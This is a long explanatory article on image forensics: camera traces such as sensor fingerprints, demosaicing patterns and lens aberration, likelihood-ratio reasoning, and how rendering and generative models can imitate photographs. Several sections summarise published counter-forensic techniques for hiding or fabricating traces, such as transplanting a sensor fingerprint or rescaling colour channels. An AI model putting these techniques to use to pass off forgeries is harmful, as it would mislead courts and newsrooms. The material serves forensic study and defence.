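# Camera artifacts as evidence that a photograph is authentic, now that optics can be simulated

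## How a photograph acquires its traces

Image forensics, which police laboratories, courts and newsrooms rely on, examines pictures to find out where they came from and whether anyone has altered them. Much of it depends on imperfections in cameras. The lens bends blue light slightly more than red, the sensor's pixels differ slightly in sensitivity, and the camera's software fills in colours that the sensor never measured. Each of these leaves a measurable mark in the image, called a camera trace, which the photographer did not intend and usually cannot see. For a long time, finding the expected traces in a picture was good reason to think that a camera had taken it. That evidence is weaker now that software can make photograph-like pictures without a camera and imitate some of the traces.

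A class trace occurs in pictures from all cameras, or from all cameras of one model, so anyone who knows the design can predict it. An individual trace belongs to one physical device. Firearms examiners have long used the same distinction. Guns of one type cut the same number of grooves into a bullet, while the fine scratches are supposedly unique to one barrel. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for US federal judges, calls the word "match" ambiguous because two items can match by belonging to the same class or by having the same source. It also suggests that judges question any expert who calls a feature individual. The word presumes that nothing else has that feature, which only data can support.

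### From the lens to the file

Light from the scene first passes through the lens, which never projects it perfectly onto the flat sensor. Böhme and Kirchner (2016), in *Media Forensics*, describe the flaws that matter most to an examiner. Radial distortion makes straight lines look curved, especially near the corners. Vignetting darkens the corners. Chromatic aberration occurs because glass refracts each wavelength by a different amount, so the red, green and blue images are slightly misaligned and leave coloured fringes along edges. The shape and strength of these flaws depend on the lens design, which many lenses share, so they count as class traces. Some cameras correct the flaws in software, which can leave other marks.

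The sensor behind the lens is a grid of silicon pixels that turn photons into electrons. The pixels measure the amount of light but not its colour, so manufacturers put a red, green or blue filter over each one, usually in a repeating two-by-two block of two greens, one red and one blue. Each pixel therefore records only one of the three colours. The filter layout is public and the same in every copy of a model, which makes it another class trace, but it becomes visible only later, when the camera fills in the missing colours.

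The sensor also adds errors. Fridrich, in *Sensor Defects in Digital Image Forensic*, writes the value that a pixel reports as

Y = I + IK + τD + c + Θ

where I is the light that fell on the pixel and everything after it is unwanted. K is a small gain error, fixed at manufacture, which makes one pixel read slightly high and its neighbour slightly low. D is the dark current: heat frees some electrons even in complete darkness, and the factor τ grows with temperature, exposure time and the ISO setting. The offset c is constant. Θ collects the random errors, among them the scatter in the number of photons that happen to arrive.

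K, D and c stay the same from one picture to the next, and their pattern over millions of pixels differs from sensor to sensor, so they are individual traces. Examiners rely mostly on K, the pattern of photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), which serves as the sensor's fingerprint. It is extremely faint: for an evenly lit mid-grey surface, Fridrich gives its average energy as 0.5, which corresponds to about 0.7 of one grey level on a scale from 0 to 255. A very high D produces a hot pixel, which is easier to spot because it appears as a bright dot at the same place in every dark picture. New defects appear as a sensor ages, and *Temporal Image Forensics* (2025) reviews attempts to date photographs by them.

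The random part, Θ, differs in every exposure, so nobody can match it between two pictures. But its strength and the way it grows with brightness depend on the type of sensor, which makes the noise level a class trace. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes guidance for forensic examiners, gives random noise a similarly limited role. Its *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025) lists random noise as a way to show that images are consistent with the same sensor manufacturer.

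The camera's image pipeline then turns raw sensor values into a viewable file. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) adopts a common sequence of white balance, clipping at the black and white levels, denoising, demosaicing, colour conversion, tone mapping and JPEG compression. Most of the class traces that examiners use come from these steps.

The clearest case is demosaicing, which uses each pixel's neighbours to fill in the two colours that the pixel did not record. In the simplest version, the green value at a red pixel is the average of the four green pixels around it. If the noise in each measured green value has variance σ², the noise in the average has variance σ²/4, so the green channel contains a chessboard of noisier and smoother values. People can't see this pattern, but it appears as a sharp peak in a Fourier transform, which breaks an image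 down into repeating patterns. Real cameras use more elaborate formulas. Verdoliva (2020), in *Media Forensics and DeepFakes*, notes that these are specific to the camera model, so a patch from another model's photograph can be detected by its different pattern.

Immediately after capture, the noise in one pixel is independent of the noise in the next, as *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (2026) explains. Every step that computes a pixel from its neighbours correlates their noise, and these correlations characterise the processing pipeline. The same steps spread out the individual traces that the sensor left. Two defective pixels within a 5 by 5 block can affect a 16 by 16 block once the camera has demosaiced and compressed the image.

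JPEG compression cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of wave patterns, divides the strength of each wave by a number from a table, and rounds the result. The rounding leaves faint seams along the block edges. Camera makers often choose their own tables, so the table can also point to a model. The way the camera's software writes the file header varies too. Klier and Baier, in *Source Camera Identification*, report an experiment in which researchers identified a phone's operating-system version with an accuracy of 0.82 by counting only the number of metadata tags it had filled in. This is also a class trace, but the class is a software version, so the trace changes with the next update.

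None of these class traces identifies a camera model by itself. Böhme and Kirchner know of no single characteristic that varies reliably between models while staying similar among all devices of one model, so identification methods combine dozens of measurements. Class traces also get mixed into estimates of a sensor's fingerprint, because an examiner who estimates it from a set of pictures picks up whatever the pipeline did to all of them. In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) tested 30 recent smartphones and found that fingerprints from phones of the same model shared a component, but also signs that a device-specific part survives.

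Much of this description applies to a camera that makes one picture from one exposure. Many phones now use computational photography instead, merging several frames or running neural networks to improve the result. Klier and Baier give the example of Google's Pixel phones, which combine several raw frames into one image, so a pixel in the file no longer corresponds to one pixel on the sensor.

Processing continues after a picture leaves the camera. Social networks shrink and recompress uploaded pictures and routinely strip their metadata. According to *Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2019), forensic analysis often works well on files close to the moment of capture, but most traces quickly become unreliable after that. Missing traces are therefore weak evidence against a picture's authenticity.

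### Pictures without a sensor

A physically based renderer is software that computes an image by simulating how light travels through a scene, given a description of its shapes, materials, lamps and camera position. A standard open-source example is pbrt. For each point on an imaginary sensor, it sends out many rays, follows them to the surfaces they hit, works out how much light those surfaces send back along each ray, and averages the results. The simulation can include the lens. To help engineers choose cameras for cars, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *A system for generating complex physically accurate sensor images for automotive applications*, extended pbrt so that rays pass through a lens of several elements whose refraction depends on wavelength. This produces coloured fringes for the same reason as in a real camera. A second program converted the light into pixel values, with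 settings for the filter pattern, pixel size, read noise and differences in sensitivity between pixels.

In 2016, Böhme and Kirchner wrote that rendering software generally did not mimic sensor noise, and they listed noise among the ways to tell a rendered image from a photograph. Liu and colleagues' simulator shows that the noise was missing only because programmers had not included it. The online textbook chapter *Image system modeling* explains how to measure a real sensor and use the measurements to set the parameters of a simulated one, which then works without any light reaching a physical sensor. Class traces are well suited to simulation because public knowledge is enough to describe them. To reproduce the fingerprint of a particular sensor, a forger would first need pictures from that device.

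A generative model is a neural network trained on many images to produce new ones, usually from a text description. In a widely used design, the diffusion model, developers add a known amount of random noise to a training image and adjust the network until it predicts the noise well. They repeat this over a vast collection of images, at every level of noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little of the predicted noise each time while the text description guides the result. No step in this procedure represents a lens, a lamp or a solid object. If the training photographs have blurred backgrounds and grain, the output tends to have them too, but their statistics may not match those of real photographs.

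3-D software and AI generators can make a picture file without a sensor, because the file holds three numbers for every pixel and the format doesn't require those numbers to come from a measurement. SWGDE accordingly classes both as computer-generated imagery.

### What a digital signature adds

A camera leaves traces by accident, and *Neural Imaging Pipelines* contrasts examining them with protecting a picture on purpose, by watermarking or signing it. A digital signature combines a hash with a pair of keys. A hash is a short number that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any size; the common SHA-256 procedure produces one that is 256 binary digits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and a file that differs anywhere gives, for all practical purposes, an unrelated one. The keys are two numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and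 shares the public key freely, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

To sign a photograph, the camera uses the photograph's hash and a private key to calculate a signature. Anyone who receives the picture can recompute the hash and use the public key to check whether the signature matches. Brightening a single pixel by one level changes the hash, so the old signature no longer matches, and making a new one that does requires the private key. The check also fails if an editor has only resized the picture for a web page.

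A capture signature is a digital signature that the camera makes when it takes the picture, and C2PA is an open industry standard for storing signed records of this sort with the file. A valid signature establishes only that somebody with the private key signed exactly these data. SWGDE similarly warns that a hash alone can prove a copy identical to its original but cannot show that the scene in it is true.

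### Three questions about one picture

People who ask whether a photograph is real often treat three questions as one: whether a camera recorded the file, whether a particular camera recorded it, and whether the picture shows what someone says it shows.

Whether an image's content is genuine and which camera took it are separate questions, and they matter to different people at different times. In a case of suspected child abuse, a laboratory may have to establish that the child in an image is real, and separately which phone took it, because the phone leads to its owner. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Image Authentication* (2021), a draft from a US committee on forensic standards, similarly distinguishes checking the claimed source of an image from checking whether its content is genuine. It leaves interpreting that content, including what happened and where, to a different examination.

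A composite of two photographs falls between a file that a camera recorded and one that no camera did, because cameras recorded nearly every pixel but none recorded the whole picture. Identifying the particular device is also a matter of degree. Klier and Baier distinguish the brand, the model, the software and the physical device, and an examiner may be able to identify the first three but not the physical device.

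Traces and signatures mostly cannot establish whether a picture shows events truthfully. An untouched photograph of an old flood misleads people when someone posts it as today's. A scene can also be staged, and OSAC does not count detecting staging as part of authentication. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Video Authentication* gives the example of a camera-original file in which people act out a script. Conversely, a rendered reconstruction of a traffic accident came from no camera but may accurately show how the cars collided.

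### Where the field came from

Jessica Fridrich dates one early step to 1999, when Kurosawa showed that hot and stuck pixels can identify a video camera if the clip contains some dark frames. Researchers then moved from single defects to statistics. Alin Popescu and Hany Farid showed that resizing or rotating a pasted object leaves regular correlations, because the software has to compute new pixels from old ones. In 2005 they used a similar idea to test for the pattern that demosaicing leaves. Micah Johnson and Farid estimated the direction of the light on different people in a picture to expose composites made from differently lit photographs. Also in 2005, Jan Lukáš, Fridrich and Miroslav Goljan reported that they could trace a digital image to its sensor by the fixed pattern in its noise. Kirchner (2022), in *Sensor Fingerprints*, counts this among the field's breakthrough discoveries.

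## What a camera trace can prove

If an examiner finds the chessboard pattern that demosaicing leaves in a disputed picture, the weight of that finding depends on how often the pattern occurs in genuine photographs and how often in fakes. The likelihood ratio is the first frequency divided by the second, and it measures how many times more probable the finding is if the picture is genuine than if it is fake. A ratio of 1 means the finding doesn't help to distinguish genuine from fake, and a ratio below 1 favours "fake". According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), the institute had worked with likelihood ratios since 2010, and other European laboratories were to follow.

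### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trace appears in 95% of genuine photographs and 2% of fakes. The other 5% of genuine photographs might be too dark for the test to work, and the 2% of fakes might show something similar by accident. Finding the trace then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.02 = 47.5 in favour of "genuine", and not finding it gives a ratio of 0.98/0.05 = 19.6 in favour of "fake".

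If half of all forgers learn to simulate the trace and succeed 95% of the time, while the rest don't change their methods, the share of fakes that show the trace rises to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 48.5%. Finding the trace then favours "genuine" by a factor of only 0.95/0.485, or about 2, but not finding it still favours "fake" by a factor of 0.515/0.05 = 10.3.

Finding the trace was strong evidence that a photograph was authentic because very few fakes had it, so a few competent forgers are enough to weaken it. If only one forger in ten simulates the trace, the ratio drops from 47.5 to 8.4. A missing trace is still strong evidence of a fake because genuine photographs rarely lack one, and forgers can't change that.

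Recompression can make a missing camera trace nearly useless as evidence that a picture is fake. Suppose 95% of genuine pictures and 48.5% of fakes start with the trace, but 60% of each group reach the examiner through a service that shrinks and recompresses them until it is gone. The trace then remains in 38% of genuine pictures and 19.4% of fakes. An examiner is still about twice as likely to find it in a genuine picture as in a fake, because recompression removed it from both groups in the same proportion. But its absence is now only 1.3 times as likely in a fake as in a genuine picture (0.806/0.62), down from about 10 times.

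| Invented situation | Genuine pictures with the trace | Fakes with the trace | Finding it favours "genuine" by | Missing it favours "fake" by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forger simulates the trace | 95% | 2% | 47.5 | 19.6 |
| One forger in ten does | 95% | 11.3% | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| Half of forgers do | 95% | 48.5% | 2.0 | 10.3 |
| Half do, and recompression strips 60% of all files | 38% | 19.4% | 2.0 | 1.3 |

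Pictures from social media are usually close to the case in the last row, so people who treat a missing trace as proof of forgery will reject genuine pictures. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on evidence before the International Criminal Court, describes how a state guilty of mistreating detainees could exploit this by claiming that someone fabricated the footage. If the footage has passed through a messaging app, a laboratory may find few camera traces to rebut that claim.

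An examiner can sometimes make a missing trace informative again by asking for a better file. Böhme and Kirchner (2012), in *Counter-Forensics*, give the example of a judge in a traffic-accident case who accepts compressed pictures because the parties e-mailed them to an insurer. A party with doubts can demand the raw files. If the other side hands over files it calls raw and they contain traces of JPEG compression, those traces are suspicious, although they were no cause for suspicion in the e-mailed copies. So the ratio depends on what people say about a file's history as well as on the file.

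It is harder to measure how often a trace appears in fakes than in genuine photographs. A laboratory can estimate the rate for genuine photographs by taking pictures with many cameras, but for fakes it needs a representative collection. Böhme and Kirchner pointed out that good forgeries took skilled manual work, so research collections consisted mostly of crude ones. Generators have since made fakes easy to collect. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, used 2,000 images that people had posted on X within about a week of the release of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. But a rate measured on casually posted pictures may not hold for a fake that somebody prepared for a trial, and it can change with the next generator. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), on AI-made images as legal evidence, lists distorted text among the once-reliable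 cues that are becoming unstable.

### Prior odds and the choice of alternatives

A likelihood ratio of 47.5 does not mean that the picture is 47.5 times more likely to be genuine than fake. That also depends on the odds before the test:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) traces this treatment of forensic evidence to the statistician Dennis Lindley's work in 1977. The expert gives the likelihood ratio, and the judge or jury sets the prior odds from everything else they know about the case.

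At the rates in the first row of the table, a newsroom that receives 10,000 pictures, 100 of them fake, would find the trace missing from 495 of the 9,900 genuine pictures and 98 of the fakes. A picture without the trace is therefore still about five times as likely to be genuine as fake, even though a fake is 19.6 times as likely as a genuine picture to lack the trace. If nine in ten pictures from an account are fake, finding the trace raises the odds that a picture is genuine from 1 to 9 to about 5 to 1. Once half of forgers can simulate the trace, a picture from that account that has it is more than four times as likely to be fake as genuine.

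Mistaking the likelihood ratio for the odds after the test is an error known as the transposed conditional or the prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic Science Activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, suggests a standard passage that experts can put in their reports to warn readers against this error.

The ratio also depends on which two explanations the examiner compares. Kirchner cites experiments on more than a million images from several thousand cameras, in which a sensor-fingerprint test attributed 97.62% of images to the right camera and matched an image to a wrong camera at a rate of 2.4 in 100,000. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 40,000 for "this camera took the picture" against "some other camera did, and the match is an accident". This leaves out the possibility that somebody copied the fingerprint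 into the picture. If one in a hundred of the pictures that did not come from the camera carried a successfully copied fingerprint (another invented figure), the ratio would fall to about 97, and lowering the accidental error rate could not raise it above 100.

Voice examiners have already faced this problem. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), a study from Brno, tested two practising examiners on a mixture of genuine and cloned recordings. Their likelihood ratios compared "same speaker" with "different speaker", and a good clone sounds like the same speaker. Two of the four fully synthetic recordings made with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator, received ratios in the range of the four genuine ones, and the examiners did not flag them as synthetic in their conclusions. Four recordings are too few to estimate an error rate, but a copied sensor fingerprint can mislead a camera examiner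 for the same reason.

### Testing one picture many ways

Examiners usually run several tests on a disputed picture, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm. If 20 independent tests each wrongly flag 5% of genuine photographs, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will flag a given genuine photograph, so someone determined to call it fake will probably find a result to cite.

Ali ran five detection methods on 200 GPT-Image-2 images and 200 real photographs from Flickr. Four were AI-image classifiers, and the fifth checked for SynthID, an invisible watermark that OpenAI had begun to add to its images. When Ali counted a picture as AI-made if any method flagged it, this caught 98% of the AI images but also mislabeled 28% of the real photographs. Requiring at least two methods to agree caught 91.5% of the AI images and mislabeled 2% of the real photographs. These methods look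 for signs of a generator, but the same arithmetic applies to combining tests that look for signs of a camera.

Agreement helped so much because the methods mostly erred on different photographs. Two classifiers produced all the false alarms, 38 from one and 22 from the other, and only four photographs were in both groups, about as many as expected by chance. But on a larger set of 2,000 real photographs, two methods gave the same wrong verdict for 33, when about 18 would be expected by chance. Some photographs evidently trigger false alarms in more than one classifier, so a second alarm is weaker evidence than one from a fully independent test. The real photographs also dated from 2004 to early 2014, and the error rates may differ for pictures from current phones.

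Even in a single test, an examiner who doesn't know how a picture was cropped has to compare its noise with the sensor fingerprint at every possible offset, and a wider search makes a chance match more likely. Kirchner recommends limiting the search when the examiner can rule out cropping, and adjusting the match threshold when the search must also cover changes such as scaling.

### Hiding traces and fabricating them

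Counter-forensics means altering an image so that a forensic test gives the wrong answer. Böhme and Kirchner formally define a test as vulnerable if someone can change its verdict on an image, using a feasible amount of computation, without changing what the image means to a viewer. They compare this research to codebreaking, which cryptographers use to test how good a cipher is. Counter-forensics can also protect people, such as a whistle-blower who may need to remove the traces that link a photograph to a phone.

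Forgers can hide traces of what they did or fabricate traces of a camera. Enlarging or rotating a pasted object, for example, leaves regular correlations between pixels. Kirchner and Böhme broke these up by shifting each pixel's position by a small random amount before computing its new value. Their method shifts pixels less near sharp edges, where the shifts would be visible, and filters the coarse parts of the picture separately. In tests on up to 200 images, it cut detection substantially, but the detector still caught 10 to 20% of the altered pictures.

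To test whether the demosaicing pattern can be fabricated, researchers took 1,000 photographs, destroyed the pattern with a smoothing filter, and then computed the smallest change to the pixel values that would bring it back. A detector that had perfectly separated the originals from the smoothed versions accepted every restored picture. But the restored pictures tended to score higher than real photographs. A camera processes and compresses the image after demosaicing, which weakens the pattern, and the researchers' program restored the pattern without this weakening. An examiner who knows how genuine scores are distributed would therefore find an unusually strong pattern suspicious, even though its score passes the threshold.

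Hiding traces is often easier than fabricating them, because ordinary recompression obscures many of them without raising suspicion. But the forger can then no longer present the file as an original. Passing a picture off as coming from a particular camera requires both hiding and fabricating, since the forger must also remove the traces of the true source. Thomas Gloe, Kirchner and two colleagues did this in 2007, when they removed one camera's sensor pattern from photographs and inserted another's.

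Böhme and Kirchner call an attack targeted if it exploits the weakness of one test, and universal if it is meant to work against tests the forger has not seen. Running every known targeted attack on one picture does not generally produce a universal attack, because the attacks interfere with each other. In 2012 they were also somewhat reassured that nobody had published an attack on forensic methods based on machine learning. Such attacks have since been published. *Adversarial mimicry attacks against image splicing forensics* (Boato, De Natale and colleagues, 2024) presents an approach that both hides manipulations and creates false detections, which could help somebody who wants a genuine picture rejected.

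### The argument from faithful simulation

If simulation can copy any trace, then perhaps no trace is evidence of anything. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The trace follows from public physics and engineering.
2. Software can compute it.
3. Forgers will bother to do so.
4. The examiner knows nothing that the forger does not.

If all four hold, fakes show the trace as often as genuine photographs do, and the likelihood ratio is 1 whether or not the examiner finds it. Böhme and Kirchner have a measure of how near a forger has come to this, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

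D = Σ P(x | genuine) · log₂ [P(x | genuine) / P(x | fake)]

The sum runs over all possible findings x, so D is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over genuine pictures. When D is 0, the examiner learns nothing. For the invented trace, D is 5.1 bits when no forgers simulate it and 0.75 bits when half of them do. It drops to 0.13 bits if recompression has also removed the trace from 60% of the files.

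For class traces, the premise about effort fails most clearly. For individual traces, the premise about public physics fails, and the premise about knowledge fails unless the forger has access to the camera.

Class traces are public, because anyone can buy a phone and measure its processing. But a forger can get a sensor's fingerprint only from that camera or its pictures. Another camera of the same model does not help, because, as Fridrich notes, the two fingerprints are statistically independent. If nobody can produce the camera or another picture from it for comparison, though, an invented pattern may look as good as a real one. A forger who submits several pictures must still use the same invented pattern in all of them, because examiners can test whether two images came from the same sensor even without the camera.

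**Software.** A programmer can probably imitate any single trace described precisely enough to test for. Imitating all of them together is harder, as the too-perfect demosaicing pattern showed. *Multimedia Forensics Is Not Computer Forensics* (Böhme, Freiling and colleagues, 2009) gave a general reason. Somebody who tampers with a computer's disk can save its earlier state and put it back, leaving no trace on the disk. A photograph depends on a scene outside the computer, which nobody can describe completely, so the forger can never be sure that nothing detectable is left. The examiner can't be sure either, because every test rests on a simplified model of genuine photographs. Böhme and colleagues thought that simulating reality in a bigger machine would not solve the problem. Physically based renderers now do a limited version of this by computing light, lens and sensor in the order in which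 a camera applies them, which avoids the mistake of restoring one step in isolation. Each trace still has to be checked to see whether the simulation is good enough.

Many people who make fakes do nothing effective to disguise them. In Ali's sample, a single commercial detector, Hive, flagged 84% of the AI images and none of the 200 real photographs. The people who posted those images had little reason to hide anything. A litigant has more reason to, and *Can You Trust What You See?* mentions a California court that rejected an AI-generated video purporting to show a real witness and imposed sanctions. Disguising a fake may also take a forger little effort, because one programmer can build a convincing lens and noise simulation into an app for others to use. Such an app can reproduce class traces, but to copy an individual trace, a forger has to collect pictures from each target camera.

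Examiners cannot keep their methods secret for long because, as Böhme and Kirchner point out, evidence in a public court has to withstand scrutiny by independent experts, who would learn the techniques. Forgers can therefore read the same papers and run the same class-trace tests on their drafts until one passes. Examiners still have the advantage of acting after the forger, so they can use methods that did not exist when the file was submitted. Their advantage can be much larger with individual traces, because the police may seize the camera and take clean test exposures, while a stranger has only the pictures that its owner published. But an owner who wants to pass off a fake as a photograph from their own phone can take the same test exposures, so a matching fingerprint proves far less when the owner may be the forger.

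## Lens aberration, distortion and blur, and how well they can be simulated

A lens leaves four kinds of mark that an examiner can measure: coloured fringes, bent straight lines, dark corners, and blur in anything away from the focal distance. A short formula predicts how each one varies across the frame. Examiners use these formulas to catch composites, since an object cut from one part of a photograph keeps the fringes and blur of that part. But a programmer can use the same formulas to add these marks to a picture that no camera took.

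### What a lens does to a picture

A lens forms red, green and blue images of slightly different sizes. They line up at the optical centre and separate towards the edges of the frame, an effect called lateral chromatic aberration. *Chromatic Aberration Recovery on Arbitrary Images* (2021) puts the shift at up to around 10 pixels. The shift is visible only in detail that runs across the line to the centre, because an edge that points at the centre is shifted along its own length. *Lateral chromatic aberration*, a page by the camera-testing company DxOMark, gives 10 micrometres on a 36 by 24 millimetre sensor as a typical acceptable shift. In the corner of such a sensor, that means one colour image is about 0.05% larger than another. If the sensor is 6,000 pixels wide, the shift is 1.7 pixels.

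Chromatic aberration also has a longitudinal form, in which the colours come into focus at different distances behind the lens, so one colour channel is blurrier than another. *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024) notes that this form appears across the whole picture, while the lateral form typically grows towards the edge.

Radial distortion is a change of magnification with distance from the centre. Software for calibrating lenses commonly writes it as

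r′ = r(1 + k₁r² + k₂r⁴)

where r is the distance from the centre at which a perfect lens would place a point, measured in focal lengths, and r′ is where the real lens places it. If k₁ = −0.2 and k₂ = −0.05, a point at r = 0.5 moves inward by 5% and a point at r = 1 by 25%. The ends of a straight line near the top of the frame are further from the centre than its middle, so they move inward more and the line bows.

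Vignetting has several causes, one of which is geometric. Light that reaches the sensor at an angle θ to the lens axis is dimmer by a factor of cos⁴θ, so at 30 degrees 56% of the light is left. Chen, Batagoda and Negrut (2025) explain the fourth power in *DiffPhysCam*, which describes a camera simulator for robotics. The lens opening and the pixel each look narrower by cos θ when seen at an angle, and the light travels further, which accounts for the remaining cos²θ. Real cameras deviate from this rule, so the simulator scales the loss by a factor that the user measures on the actual camera.

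Defocus depends on distance. A lens focused at distance U turns a point at another distance d into a disc, whose diameter in pixels is

D = f² · |d − U| / (N · C · d · (U − f))

where f is the focal length, N the f-number and C the width of a pixel. Take a 50 mm lens at f/2, focused on a person 2 metres away, and pixels 6 micrometres wide. A lamp 10 metres away becomes a disc about 85 pixels across. At f/16 the disc is only about 11 pixels across. Two objects at the same distance must have equal discs, so a figure that is much sharper than the chair it sits on is suspicious.

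Photographs often carry the f-number and focal length in their metadata, so an examiner can also check whether the blur matches those settings. But the focus distance is usually missing or unreliable, as Shrivastava, Barnes and colleagues (2025) note in *Fine-grained Defocus Blur Control for Generative Image Models*. The examiner has to estimate it from whatever looks sharpest.

### Finding a pasted object by its colour fringes

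Johnson and Farid (2006), in *Exposing Digital Forgeries Through Chromatic Aberration*, made a tampering test out of lateral chromatic aberration. Their model starts from Snell's law, the rule for how light bends on entering a material. A ray that arrives at the lens leaves it at an angle θr for red light and θb for blue, with

n_r sin θr = n_b sin θb

where n_r and n_b are the refractive indices of the glass for the two colours. On a sensor at distance f behind the lens, the ray lands at x = f tan θ. The two angles differ so little that their cosines are nearly equal, which gives n_r x_r ≈ n_b x_b, or

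x_r ≈ αx_b, with α = n_b / n_r

One colour image is therefore the other expanded by a constant factor about the optical centre. In lenses with many elements that centre is often not the middle of the picture, so the full model has three unknowns, the factor α and the centre's coordinates (x₀, y₀):

x_r = α(x_b − x₀) + x₀
y_r = α(y_b − y₀) + y₀

If α is 1.001, a point 2,000 pixels to the right of the centre in one colour lands at 2,002 in the other, a shift of 2 pixels outward. A point 2,000 pixels to the left also shifts 2 pixels outward, to the left. If a forger copies a person from the left edge and pastes them at the right edge, the person still has a shift of 2 pixels to the left, while everything around them shifts to the right, a difference of 180 degrees.

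The model also predicts which forgeries the test will miss. If the forger mirrors the person before pasting, the shift reverses too and points the right way again. If the forger keeps the person on the same side but moves them from 2,000 to 1,000 pixels from the center, the shift still points the right way and only its size is wrong, at twice what it should be.

Johnson and Farid's program estimates the three unknowns from an ordinary picture by trying many combinations, resizing the red channel for each, and keeping the combination that makes the red and green channels most predictable from each other. It then does the same for blue and green. To test its accuracy, they photographed a back-lit board with about 500 holes in view, using a Nikon camera with two zoom lenses, and measured the distance between the colour images of each hole. The scaling factors ranged from 0.9987 to 1.0009, a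 shift of at most about 2.4 pixels in the corners of their 3,020 by 2,008 pixel pictures.

They then ran the program on 205 photographs of natural scenes and compared the estimated direction of the shift with the direction measured from the board. JPEG compression made the estimates somewhat worse:

| File | Average error in direction | Pictures with an error below 60 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 20.3° | 96.6% |
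| JPEG, quality 95 | 26.1° | 93.7% |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 26.7° | 93.4% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 28.9° | 93.2% |

To locate a pasted object, the program compares the estimate for the whole picture with estimates for 300-by-300-pixel blocks that contain enough detail. In genuine photographs, 98% of these blocks agreed with the whole picture to within 60 degrees, so Johnson and Farid flagged blocks that differed by more if the average shift exceeded 0.15 pixels. They tested 50 blocks per photograph, so a 2% error rate means about one wrongly flagged block in each genuine photograph, before the 0.15-pixel condition removes some of them. The program also flagged the altered parts of three doctored pictures, but three are too few to estimate how often it would miss a forgery.

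Yerushalmy and Hel-Or (2010), in *Digital Image Forgery Detection Based on Lens and Sensor Aberration*, measured error rates on 45 forged JPEG pictures. In each one they had replaced four patches, each 4% of the picture, with patches from another photograph. In their tests, Johnson and Farid's method flagged 96% of the pasted patches but also 89% of the untouched regions. A flag was therefore only 1.08 times as likely on a pasted patch as on a genuine region, which makes it nearly worthless as evidence. This may be partly because they flagged any region whose estimated optical centre was not within 4% of the picture's centre, a rule that looks much stricter than a 60-degree difference in direction. Their pictures were also small, at most 2,048 by 1,536 pixels.

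Their own method uses purple fringing, a blue-purple halo along high-contrast edges. They attribute it to the lens together with the sensor, where electrons from a very bright pixel may spill into its neighbours. The halo lies on the side of a bright object that faces away from the centre of the picture. The program estimates the centre from hundreds or thousands of halos and flags regions whose halos don't match it. It caught about 70% of the pasted patches and flagged 6% of the untouched regions, so a flag was nearly 12 times as likely on a pasted patch. That is much better, but a picture has 25 regions of this size, so if the errors were independent, 79% of genuine pictures would have at least one region flagged.

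An object pasted at the same position relative to the centre as in its source has the right fringes, so both methods tend to miss it. Yerushalmy and Hel-Or describe a picture with several pasted ducks, in which their program found only the one that had been moved from its original position.

The same measurements can expose cropping. If the halos imply a centre far from the middle of the picture, someone has probably cropped it. Yerushalmy and Hel-Or removed a third of each picture, from one side at a time, and had the program estimate the original frame. On average, the area shared by the estimated and true frames was 80% of the area they covered together. Neural networks can learn to use this cue even when nobody trains them to. *Dissecting Image Crops* (2020) describes a network that researchers trained to judge the relative position of two patches of a photograph. They found that it could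 also locate a patch within the frame, apparently by its chromatic aberration.

Mayer and Stamm (2018), in *Accurate and Efficient Image Forgery Detection Using Lateral Chromatic Aberration*, improved the statistics of fringe-based detection by modelling how far local and whole-picture estimates of the aberration normally differ and deriving a test from that model. The test significantly outperformed earlier methods, and their new way of measuring the shift was about a hundred times faster. Chen and Fang (2015), in *Detection of Digital Image Forgery Based on Chromatic Aberration*, used longitudinal chromatic aberration instead, looking for objects whose colour blur doesn't fit the rest of the picture. *Image Splicing Detection Using Inherent Lens Radial Distortion* (2011) proposed a similar check for bent lines, but it needs something in the scene known to be straight, such as the edge of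 a building.

A forger can hide inconsistent lateral chromatic aberration in a pasted object by resizing the object's colour channels by slightly different amounts. Mayer (2019), in *Image forgery detection using deep learning and signal processing methods*, showed how to do this and how to detect it. The resizing leaves differences between the channels, which Mayer and Stamm measure in *Countering Anti-Forensics of Lateral Chromatic Aberration*. How well this detection works depends on the size of the patch and how much the forger rescaled it.

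Cameras can also correct lateral aberration, the shift between colour channels, in honest photographs. *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* describes the usual remedy as a stored table of corrections for the lens type. After a good correction, the colour channels line up everywhere, so a test that compares shifts can't flag an object pasted in from an equally well corrected photograph. The correction also resizes colour channels, so an honest picture may contain the same differences that are supposed to reveal a forgery. An examiner would need other pictures from the claimed camera to tell a corrected photograph from a forged one.

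Shrinking a picture does not change α, but it reduces the shift in pixels. If correction has left α at 1.0002, the shift in the corner of a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photograph is half a pixel. After a website has shrunk the picture to a quarter of its width, the shift is 0.125 pixels, which is below Johnson and Farid's 0.15-pixel threshold. Shrinking also makes uncorrected pictures harder to test, because the smaller picture has room for only six separate blocks of 300 by 300 pixels, and a pasted face that was 400 pixels wide now fills about a ninth of one block. The test was designed for large files straight from the camera, and few disputed pictures are in that form.

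### Tracing rays through a lens

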